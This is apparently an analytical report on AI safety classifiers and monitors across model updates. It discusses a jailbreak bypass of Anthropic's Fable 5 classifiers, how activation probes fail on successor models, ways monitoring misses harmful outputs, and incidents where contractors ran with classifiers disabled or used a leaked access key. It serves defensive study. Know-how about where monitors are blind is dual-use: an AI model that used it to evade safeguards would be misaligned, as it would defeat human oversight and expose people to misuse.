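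Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. It tested less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and many of them could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By this account, the Amazon researchers got into the classifiers' safety margin but did not reach the abilities that set Fable 5 apart. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself while its newest product was off the market, so it had an interest in finding the bypass minor. The comparison is still sensible, because it measures what the bypass added to what an attacker already had.

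Anthropic nevertheless trained an improved classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rare cases it misses, the answer may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

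The 99% figure is weak evidence that the classifier would stop other attacks. A classifier trained to recognise one technique should recognise it, but catching the variations an attacker would try next is harder. Anthropic didn't publish the number of attempts behind the figure, so outsiders can't tell how precise it is.

The episode shows that a developer can retrain a classifier quickly when it has to. At most 18 days passed between the order and the announcement of the new classifier, including the time Anthropic spent reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. But the classifier guarded the same model before and after retraining, so the episode provides no evidence about whether a classifier works on a successor.

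How urgently a bypass needs fixing also depends heavily on policy. In June, a bypass that got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities was part of the reason the model went offline for more than two weeks. By September, Anthropic was allowing Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

### OpenAI's monitor and the Astra launch

The two tiers of OpenAI's biology monitor, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, may need retraining at different times. The first tier only detects whether text is about biology, so it will probably still pass an answer to the second tier when a successor describes a biological method that the old model couldn't describe. It could fail, though, if the successor put biological content into code or data files that never mention the subject in ordinary words. The second tier is more likely to need new examples because it has to determine whether the unfamiliar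 method is dangerous. If only one tier performs poorly on the successor's text, the developer can retrain that tier alone.

OpenAI announced Astra on 1 September 2026 as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Its account of Astra focuses on how the model itself was trained. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count the models' own refusals, so they do not show how many harmful completions the classifiers would catch.

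OpenAI was also rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that its safeguards still covered them, and starting a new round of attacks. The reruns test old defences on a new model, but they may barely test the classifiers. If Astra refused the old jailbreaks at the same 91.5% rate, fewer than one attempt in ten would produce an answer for an output classifier to judge. To test the classifier thoroughly, OpenAI would need to run the same attacks on a helpful-only version of Astra.

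OpenAI added activation classifiers to its safeguards with GPT-5.6 and says it built on those improvements for Astra. If Astra's safeguards include activation classifiers, OpenAI must have trained new ones, because each one depends on the internals of a particular model.

### Why a new model needs a new probe

An activation probe multiplies each of the guarded model's internal numbers by a weight and adds up the results. With $\psi_t$ for the list of numbers at token $t$, $W$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant, its raw score is

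$$
z_t=W^\top\psi_t+b .
$$

The probe that Cunningham and colleagues fitted to Claude Sonnet 4 uses numbers from every layer of the model. They give the example of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, for which a probe needs 188,416 weights. If the successor has more layers or wider ones, its probe needs a different number of weights, so the old weights don't fit.

Matching lengths would not solve the problem, because the order of the numbers inside a network is arbitrary. Suppose someone shuffles the positions in every layer and rearranges the weights that use them to match. The network then produces exactly the same text as before, but its internal list is now $P\psi_t$, where $P$ is the shuffle. The old probe would compute $W^\top P\psi_t$, which pairs each weight with the wrong number. The correct weights are now $PW$, since

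$$
(PW)^\top P\psi_t=W^\top P^\top P\psi_t=W^\top\psi_t .
$$

Two models trained separately from scratch differ by much more than the order of their internal numbers, so there is no reason to expect a probe fitted to the old one to work on the new one. If the developer has only trained the old model a little further, most of its internal numbers keep roughly their old meanings, and the old probe may still work to some extent. The developer can test this by running the probe, but refitting it is usually easy enough that there is little reason to rely on its old weights.

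To refit the probe, the developer runs labelled exchanges through the successor, records its internal states, and fits new weights to them. The new probe's scores will be on a different scale, so the developer also has to reset the threshold above which an exchange goes to the second classifier. If the system combines the two classifiers' scores, the developer has to check the weight given to each score too.

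Refitting a probe to the successor can leave distribution shift in place. The developer can fit the new probe using only existing examples, because the successor produces internal states for any text it processes, including the old generator's answers. But the training data then lacks the states that occur when the successor writes harmful content itself, so the probe may miss new content for the same reason a text classifier would. The training exchanges should therefore include some of the successor's own harmful and harmless answers.

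A text classifier has no such mismatch, so the developer can run it unchanged. If it has passed its own test on the successor, it can keep working while the developer refits the probe.

### A claim that every update breaks the classifier

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, argue that developers should retrain safety classifiers at every model update. They report that a classifier's AUROC fell from 85–90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing, when they changed its inputs by what they describe as roughly one degree. The experiment doesn't establish that real updates would have the same effect, so it doesn't show that carrying a classifier over is always unsafe.

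Sahoo and colleagues took 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments on news sites that people had rated for toxicity. They ran the comments through two small Qwen models and recorded each model's internal state at the last token. Each state is a vector of 896 or 1,024 numbers, called an embedding, which they scaled to length 1. They then trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 7,000 of the embeddings and tested it on 2,000 others.

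The study imitated a model update by altering the test embeddings mathematically, without updating either model or changing the classifier. Its appendix defines three kinds of drift, all controlled by one number, $\sigma$. By simple geometry, the same $\sigma$ turns an 896-dimensional embedding by very different angles depending on the kind of drift.

| Kind of drift | What happens to each embedding | Turn at $\sigma=0.02$ | Turn at $\sigma=0.15$ |
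|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Random noise of size $\sigma$ in every dimension | about 31° | about 77° |
| Directional | One step of length $\sigma$ in a fixed direction | about 1° | about 9° |
| Subspace | A partial rotation | about 2° | about 14° |

The stated one degree therefore fits directional drift but not Gaussian drift. Gaussian noise adds up over the dimensions, and its total length is about

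$$
\sigma\sqrt d=0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx 0.60 .
$$

Nearly all of that noise is at right angles to the original embedding, which has length 1, so it turns the embedding by about $\arctan 0.60$, or 31 degrees. Noise of 0.02 is about 60% of the size of a typical number in such an embedding, which is about 0.033. A collapse under Gaussian noise is believable, but it shows only that the classifier fails when noise obscures much of its input. By the same arithmetic, noise of 0.01 turns an embedding by about 17 degrees, and Sahoo and colleagues report that drift below that level lowered AUROC by less than 5%.

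Directional drift really is small, but then the reported collapse is hard to explain. Sahoo and colleagues add the same vector $\sigma v$ to every embedding. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$, the new score is

$$
w^\top(z+\sigma v)+b=(w^\top z+b)+\sigma\,w^\top v .
$$

The last term is the same for every comment, so adding it doesn't change the order of the scores, which is all AUROC depends on. Suppose two toxic comments score 3 and 2, and two harmless ones score 1 and 0. If drift lowers every score by 5, the toxic comments still rank first and AUROC is still perfect. A classifier with its threshold at 1.5 would now miss both toxic comments, but lowering the threshold would fix that without retraining.

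Sahoo and colleagues scale the embeddings back to length 1 after the shift, which can slightly change the order of the scores. At $\sigma=0.02$, the scaling typically differs between comments by less than 0.1%, so it should reorder only scores that were almost tied. Yet they report that all three kinds of drift lowered AUROC to between about 46% and 52% at the largest $\sigma$. Their published code, which other researchers can check, may differ from the equation in the appendix, for example by drawing a new direction for each comment.

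The appendix also includes an estimate meant to explain the collapse under Gaussian noise, but it predicts a much milder effect. For a typical score of 1, the estimate gives noise with a variance of about 0.36, or a standard deviation of 0.6, which would push the score below zero only about 5% of the time. The estimate probably fails because it leaves out a training step in which Sahoo and colleagues divide each dimension by its spread across comments. That spread is at most about 0.033 in a typical dimension, so the division makes the noise at least about 30 times larger.

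They also report that embeddings from the instruction-tuned model separated toxic from harmless comments about 20% less well than those from the base model, and conclude that training a model to behave well makes it harder to guard. But the base model had 0.6 billion parameters and the tuned one had 4 billion, so the difference could come from size, tuning or both.

The call for retraining is untested, because Sahoo and colleagues never retrained the classifier after the drift. Gaussian noise would also be a poor test of retraining, because it moves every embedding independently and destroys information that no new classifier could recover. A real model update moves the embeddings of similar texts in similar ways, so a retrained classifier can learn the new arrangement.

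Sahoo and colleagues are much less cautious in their main text than in the appendix, where they acknowledge that their drift may not resemble real updates and list the size of real drift as an open question.

### What the drift experiment means for text classifiers

Sahoo and colleagues kept the comments identical throughout their experiment, so it does not predict how well a text classifier will work on a successor. A text classifier has its own network, which stays the same when the guarded model changes. If the old model and the successor give the same answer to the same request, the classifier gives both answers the same score. Detection changes only because the successor writes different answers.

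Their warning does apply to a text classifier if the developer replaces its base model but keeps the small final layer trained on the old one. The final layer would then receive numbers it was never fitted to, as an old probe would on a new guarded model. Fine-tuning the new base and the final layer together avoids this.

After the drift, only 51.7% of verdicts were correct, but the classifier's average confidence had fallen only from 0.85 to 0.73. Noise can push a score far onto the wrong side of the threshold, so a wrong verdict can look as certain as a right one. A developer therefore can't conclude that a classifier still works because it gives confident scores on the successor's text. The developer needs to test it on answers whose correct labels are known.

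### Retraining at every release or after a failed test

Refitting probes for every new model is the right rule. The case for always retraining text classifiers is weaker but still reasonable. Testing the old classifier requires harmful completions from the successor, and a developer that can produce those for a test can produce more for training. Retraining before release also avoids a rush to retrain afterwards.

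The main argument against retraining is that much of the evidence for the old classifier doesn't apply to the new one. The 1,000 hours of outside attacks on Fable 5 tested its launch classifiers, not the one Anthropic trained in June. Anthropic had that classifier retested and opened a new programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks, but human testing takes time. Retraining can also raise false positives, as it did in June, or weaken the classifier against an attack it used to stop.

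A developer can limit this risk by training a new classifier at each release without committing to use it. The developer would run the old and new classifiers on the same held-out answers from the successor, at the same false-positive rate, and repeat the old jailbreak tests on both. The training and test answers should come from different questions. If the new classifier is only slightly better on the successor's text, the old one may still be the better choice because the developer has a longer record of attacks on it.

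A developer that retrains its classifier only after a failed test has to be careful about what it compares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it accepts a drop in the detection rate of up to two percentage points and uses the same classifier on four successive models.

| Guarded model | Detection rate | Fall from the previous model | Fall from the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97.0% | | |
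| Second | 95.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Third | 94.0% | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Fourth | 92.5% | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |

If the developer compares each successor only with the model before it, the classifier passes at every change of model. By the fourth model, though, it misses 75 of every 1,000 harmful completions instead of 30. If the developer compares each successor with the first model, the classifier fails at the third model, and the developer retrains it then.

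## Checking detection after release

A classifier that passes its tests on the successor can miss more harmful outputs once the public starts using the model. Users make requests that testers didn't anticipate, attackers share bypasses, and engineers change the software around the classifier. The developer has to find the resulting misses in live traffic, where outputs haven't been labeled as harmful or harmless.

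### Why a drop is hard to see

When a classifier misses a harmful completion, the system records an ordinary exchange, and the user, who got what they asked for, has no reason to report it. Leong points out that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until someone supplies correct labels.

Correct labels for misuse come late, if at all. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 through August 2026, so some cases were months old when the public learned of them, though the company may have acted sooner. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) says that none of the cases involved Fable or the Mythos models, except one attempt to train another model on their output. That could mean the stricter classifiers worked, or that investigators had not yet found the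 misuse they missed. Some biology cases may never be labelled correctly, because the same answer can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon.

Harmful exchanges are also rare. If 20 in every million were harmful, to use an invented rate, a classifier that detects 95% of them would miss one in a random sample of a million exchanges. If detection fell to 90%, it would miss two. Reviewers who read the whole sample and found two misses couldn't conclude that detection had fallen, because even at 95% detection they would find two or more about a quarter of the time. Telling the two detection rates apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly nine million exchanges. A language model could read that many, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless exchange in a thousand, people would have to pick out 18 misses from 9,000 false alarms.

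### Reading what scored just below the threshold

Reviewers find more misses per hour if they draw most of their sample from exchanges that scored just below the classifier's threshold. For example, if the threshold were 0.9 and the classifier had let ten million exchanges through, reviewers would mostly sample those that scored just under 0.9.

| Score | Exchanges let through | Reviewed | Found harmful | Estimated misses |
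|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 3 | 60 |
| Below 0.3 | 9,890,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

Because reviewers read a larger share of some bands than others, the developer has to scale each band's count back up. If band $k$ holds $N_k$ exchanges, and reviewers read $n_k$ and find $h_k$ harmful, the estimated number of misses is

$$
\sum_k N_k\,\frac{h_k}{n_k}=80+60+0=140 .
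$$

If the classifier flagged 1,860 harmful completions over the same period, its detection rate appears to be 93%. But even after finding no harm in 5,000 low-scoring exchanges, a harm rate of 0.06% in the low-scoring band is still plausible, and the band is so large that this would mean about 5,900 misses. The detection rate could then be as low as 23%.

Near-threshold review works well when the successor's harmful text is slightly less familiar to the classifier and scores a little lower, but badly when the successor describes a method the classifier doesn't recognise at all, because those answers score in the lowest band. To find them, the developer has to select exchanges by something other than the classifier's score, such as a stronger model's assessment, the subject, or earlier flags on the account.

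Automatic filters that reduce the number of records reviewers have to read can also discard the ones they are looking for. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes a pipeline that checks how Claude behaves when Anthropic's staff use it. The pipeline's second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true positives. Researchers then read around 50 of the remaining records a week.

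### Replaying known harmful completions

The developer can keep a fixed set of the successor's harmful completions from the pre-release test and send them through the live system every day. An unchanged text classifier gives an unchanged text the same score, apart from tiny numerical differences. If the system flagged 940 of 1,000 stored completions at launch and flags 925 today, something in the software has changed, possibly the threshold, the template around the text, the length at which the system cuts long answers, or the classifier itself.

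For the same reason, a replay can't reveal a change in what people ask. The count would stay at 940 even if all misusers had moved to a subject where the classifier catches nothing. When the developer updates the guarded model, it should also replay the stored prompts to a helpful-only version of the update and grade the new answers.

The stored test text has to enter the system at the same point as users' text, on every platform that offers the model. It also has to stay out of the classifier's training data, or the classifier might score well only because it has memorised the text. Examples that the classifier is later found to miss should go in a second set, so that results on the first remain comparable over time.

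### Testing the stream of scores

A third method needs no labels. The developer records the distribution of the classifier's scores under normal conditions and raises an alarm when recent scores differ from it. Leong's June 2026 study tested this on four classifiers, all scoring prompts rather than answers: two small ones built on the DeBERTa language model, Llama Guard 3, and Google's ShieldGemma.

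The main test uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. For every possible score $x$, let $\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the share of reference scores at or below $x$, and $\hat F_w(x)$ the share among the latest $w$ scores. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$
D_w=\sup_x\big|\hat F_w(x)-\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\big| .
$$

If 95% of reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 60% of recent ones are, the gap at 0.2 is 0.35.

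Even normal traffic produces some gap, so Leong set the alarm level by experiment. He ran 50 streams of harmless prompts, noted the largest gap in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those 50 gaps. He then built test streams of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source. The first $w$ scores served as the reference, with $w$ set to either 100 or 200. The table shows the average number of prompts between the change and the alarm.

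| Second part of the stream | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation (also DeBERTa) | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts reworded by GPT-4o | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Prompts in Singlish, a Singaporean mix of languages | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Harmful text inside long harmless text | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Jailbreaks from public collections | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
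| Harmful prompts with strings optimised to fool a classifier | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

All 800 runs eventually raised an alarm, and Leong counted 694 of them (86.8%) as valid detections. In the other 106, the alarm came before the change, or a matching stream with no change also raised an alarm.

These delays are short partly because the whole stream changed at once, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Many alarms may therefore have come from classifiers correctly giving harmful prompts high scores. Two of the sources also contained text that didn't match their names. The software cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 long examples. A manual check found that 14% to 20% of the reworded prompts were refusals by GPT-4o.

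Depending on the classifier, 2.0% to 9.5% of harmless 500-prompt streams triggered a false alarm. A service with a million exchanges a day handles the equivalent of 2,000 such streams, so the same settings could produce 40 to 190 false alarms daily. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%.

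### Other tests on the same stream

Leong also tried a scan martingale, which works like a series of bets that the scores have changed. Each new score gets a p-value, $p$, that is small if the score is unusual compared with 500 harmless reference scores. The bettor's money is then multiplied by

$$
\kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},\qquad \kappa=0.3 .
$$

An ordinary score with $p=0.5$ roughly halves a bet's money, and the most unusual score possible, with $p\approx0.004$, multiplies it by about 14. Leong kept 50 overlapping bets running and raised an alarm when any of them reached 1,000 times its stake, so three extreme scores in a row were enough. This method gave false alarms on at most 1% of harmless streams without separate tuning for each classifier, but it was much less sensitive on some classifiers. When 20% of Llama Guard's traffic changed gradually, the betting method caught 13% of the changes,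 compared with 97% for the KS test.

Another betting test, which uses all the scores since monitoring began, detected every change in 120 streams. Leong had reported in an earlier version of the study that it beat the KS test on weak changes, but withdrew that claim after giving both tests the same 500 reference scores. When the changed share of traffic rose gradually to 30%, the KS test then needed an average of 71.5 prompts to detect the change, compared with 122.6 for the betting test. The KS test was also faster on abrupt changes, averaging 27.5 prompts against 35.7.

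Leong simulated two older methods for detecting small, lasting changes. CUSUM adds up small excesses until they pass a limit, and EWMA keeps a running average that favours recent scores. When 4% of traffic changed, both detected it at least 80% of the time, after about 930 exchanges. The KS test needed 20% of traffic to change. The simulation drew its scores from an idealised distribution. On mixed traffic, CUSUM gave contradictory results, raising false alarms on nearly every stream in one run and on 6.6% in another.

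### A drop on rare text barely moves the scores

Even 4% is probably far more than the share of traffic that is misuse. At the hypothetical rate of 20 harmful exchanges per million, 4% is 2,000 times the actual share.

The limit follows from how the KS statistic works. Let $\varepsilon$ be the harmful share of traffic, $G$ the score distribution of harmless text, and $H$ and $H'$ the distributions of harmful text before and after detection falls. The overall distribution changes from $(1-\varepsilon)G+\varepsilon H$ to $(1-\varepsilon)G+\varepsilon H'$, so the largest gap between them is

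$$
\varepsilon\,\sup_x|H'(x)-H(x)|\le\varepsilon .
$$

With 20 harmful exchanges per million, the gap can't exceed 0.00002, even if the classifier goes from catching all of them to catching none. In one of Leong's setups with the larger reference, the alarm level was much higher, at 0.187.

A small experiment in the same study shows the problem directly. Leong took 22 harmful prompts altered to fool DeBERTa and streamed them past its monitor. DeBERTa gave the fooling prompts scores near 0.01, like those of harmless text, and the monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. (The cut at 1,000 characters had removed the alteration from four of the 22.)

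A launch also changes the scores of ordinary text. If the successor writes longer answers, that alone may set off an alarm on the first day. The developer then has to collect a new reference from the successor's traffic, and the monitor will treat any detection already lost as normal. Restricting the test to sensitive subjects helps, but perhaps not enough. If a filter kept only 1,000 of the million exchanges, including all 20 harmful ones, misuse would still make up only 2% of those tested.

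### Correcting verdicts after an alarm

Leong also tested whether the system could correct itself without new labels. He used conformal prediction, which gives each text a set of plausible labels. The set can contain "harmless", "harmful", both or neither, and the system abstains unless it contains exactly one. Leong aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that the set would include the correct label for 90% of texts.

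After an alarm, the method reweights the old calibration examples so that those resembling the new traffic count for more. A logistic regression on the classifiers' internal states estimates the weights, which Leong limited to between 0.1 and 10. The results for reworded harmful prompts were:

| Classifier | Coverage before the change | After, uncorrected | After, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
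| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

The correction failed for three of the four classifiers because the regression separated old and new text perfectly. No old example resembled the new traffic, so every old example received the same minimum weight and the correction had almost no effect. Compressing the internal states to 32 numbers before estimating the weights prevented this. On public jailbreaks, compression raised Llama Guard's coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69.0% to 89.5%. Leong did not measure whether it also restored coverage on the other kinds of change.

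High coverage doesn't guarantee high detection either. A system that always answered "harmless or harmful" would have 100% coverage without classifying anything, and Leong did not measure how often the corrected system abstained. His calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so both the wording and the labels changed in his test. The sensible response to an alarm is for the developer to have people label a sample of the new traffic.

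### Bug bounties and outside testers

Outside testers supply confirmed examples of failures, which the other methods lack. Anthropic opened a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It plans to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

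The choice of tester matters. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's risk report that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. Anthropic also aims to have an internal team that outperforms all its bug-bounty participants combined.

The number of reported bypasses doesn't measure the detection rate, because it depends on how many people are looking for bypasses and how much they are paid. A month without reports may mean that the classifier is strong or that testers have stopped looking. The developer can check whether a reported bypass is related to the change of model by running the same attack on helpful-only versions of both models and comparing the classifier's results.

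### Launching with a wide safety margin

All these methods take time to produce evidence. In the meantime, Anthropic used the wide safety margin described earlier for Fable 5, sending any request that didn't look clearly safe to an Opus model. This was Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity in June and Opus 5 for biology by August.

A wide margin on the input classifier helps with an untested successor because the classifier can act on a request before the successor writes anything. In an invented example, people send 1,000 harmful requests, and the input classifier stops 900 with a normal margin and 980 with a wide one. The developer doesn't know how well the output classifier handles the successor's writing and estimates that it catches between 60% and 95% of harmful completions. Between 5 and 40 harmful completions then reach users with the normal margin, compared with between 1 and 8 with the wide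 one. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the 20 requests that pass the wide margin are likely to be the best disguised.

The margin can't catch a request that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. The fallback is also only as safe as the weaker model. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much. A developer that upgrades its fallback model has to check that the same is true of the new one.

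Most of the burden falls on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Programmers got more fallbacks during routine debugging after the June retraining. The August update reduced the burden on many patients, biology students and clinicians, but Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic now offers verified life scientists several of its models with more permissive biology safeguards.

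A wide margin also makes monitoring harder, because the successor answers few doubtful requests in live traffic. Before narrowing the margin, the developer should give a sample of the blocked requests to the helpful-only successor in a closed environment and run the output classifier on its answers.

### When the system around the classifier fails

Even a good classifier can't prevent misuse if the surrounding software doesn't act on its flags. In Anthropic's 2025 bug-bounty programme, an error in that software let users see up to 128 tokens after a flag. A test of the classifier alone would have counted those answers as caught. Finding the error would have required a test that records what reaches the user's screen.

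Monitoring software can also record a missing verdict as a harmless one. Leong tested reasoning models as monitors and found that, with a tight limit on output length, they used all their tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, which the software recorded as a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. To return valid scores half the time, OpenAI's o3 needed 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts and 117 on harmful prompts with optimised strings attached. A developer who tested only on harmless text could therefore choose a limit that is too low for attacks.

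Anthropic's *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) describes the largest known gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biology classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers would not have noticed that flags were missing.

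Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, about nine per million exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from attack exercises. Staff read those 62 transcripts and 30 from the exercises, and found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, although reviewing people's messages could miss an innocent-looking request that drew a harmful answer. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

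In a second incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biology classifiers that could block them. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. thezvi argues that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have bypassed them rather than fooled them.

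Anthropic now considers it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere. Retraining would not close them, and score monitoring can't reveal traffic that nobody logs. Replaying a few known harmful completions through the contractor platforms would have exposed the first gap on any day of those eleven months. If the system normally logs a verdict for every exchange, counting the verdicts would also have exposed it, because the count would have been zero on platforms that averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day.
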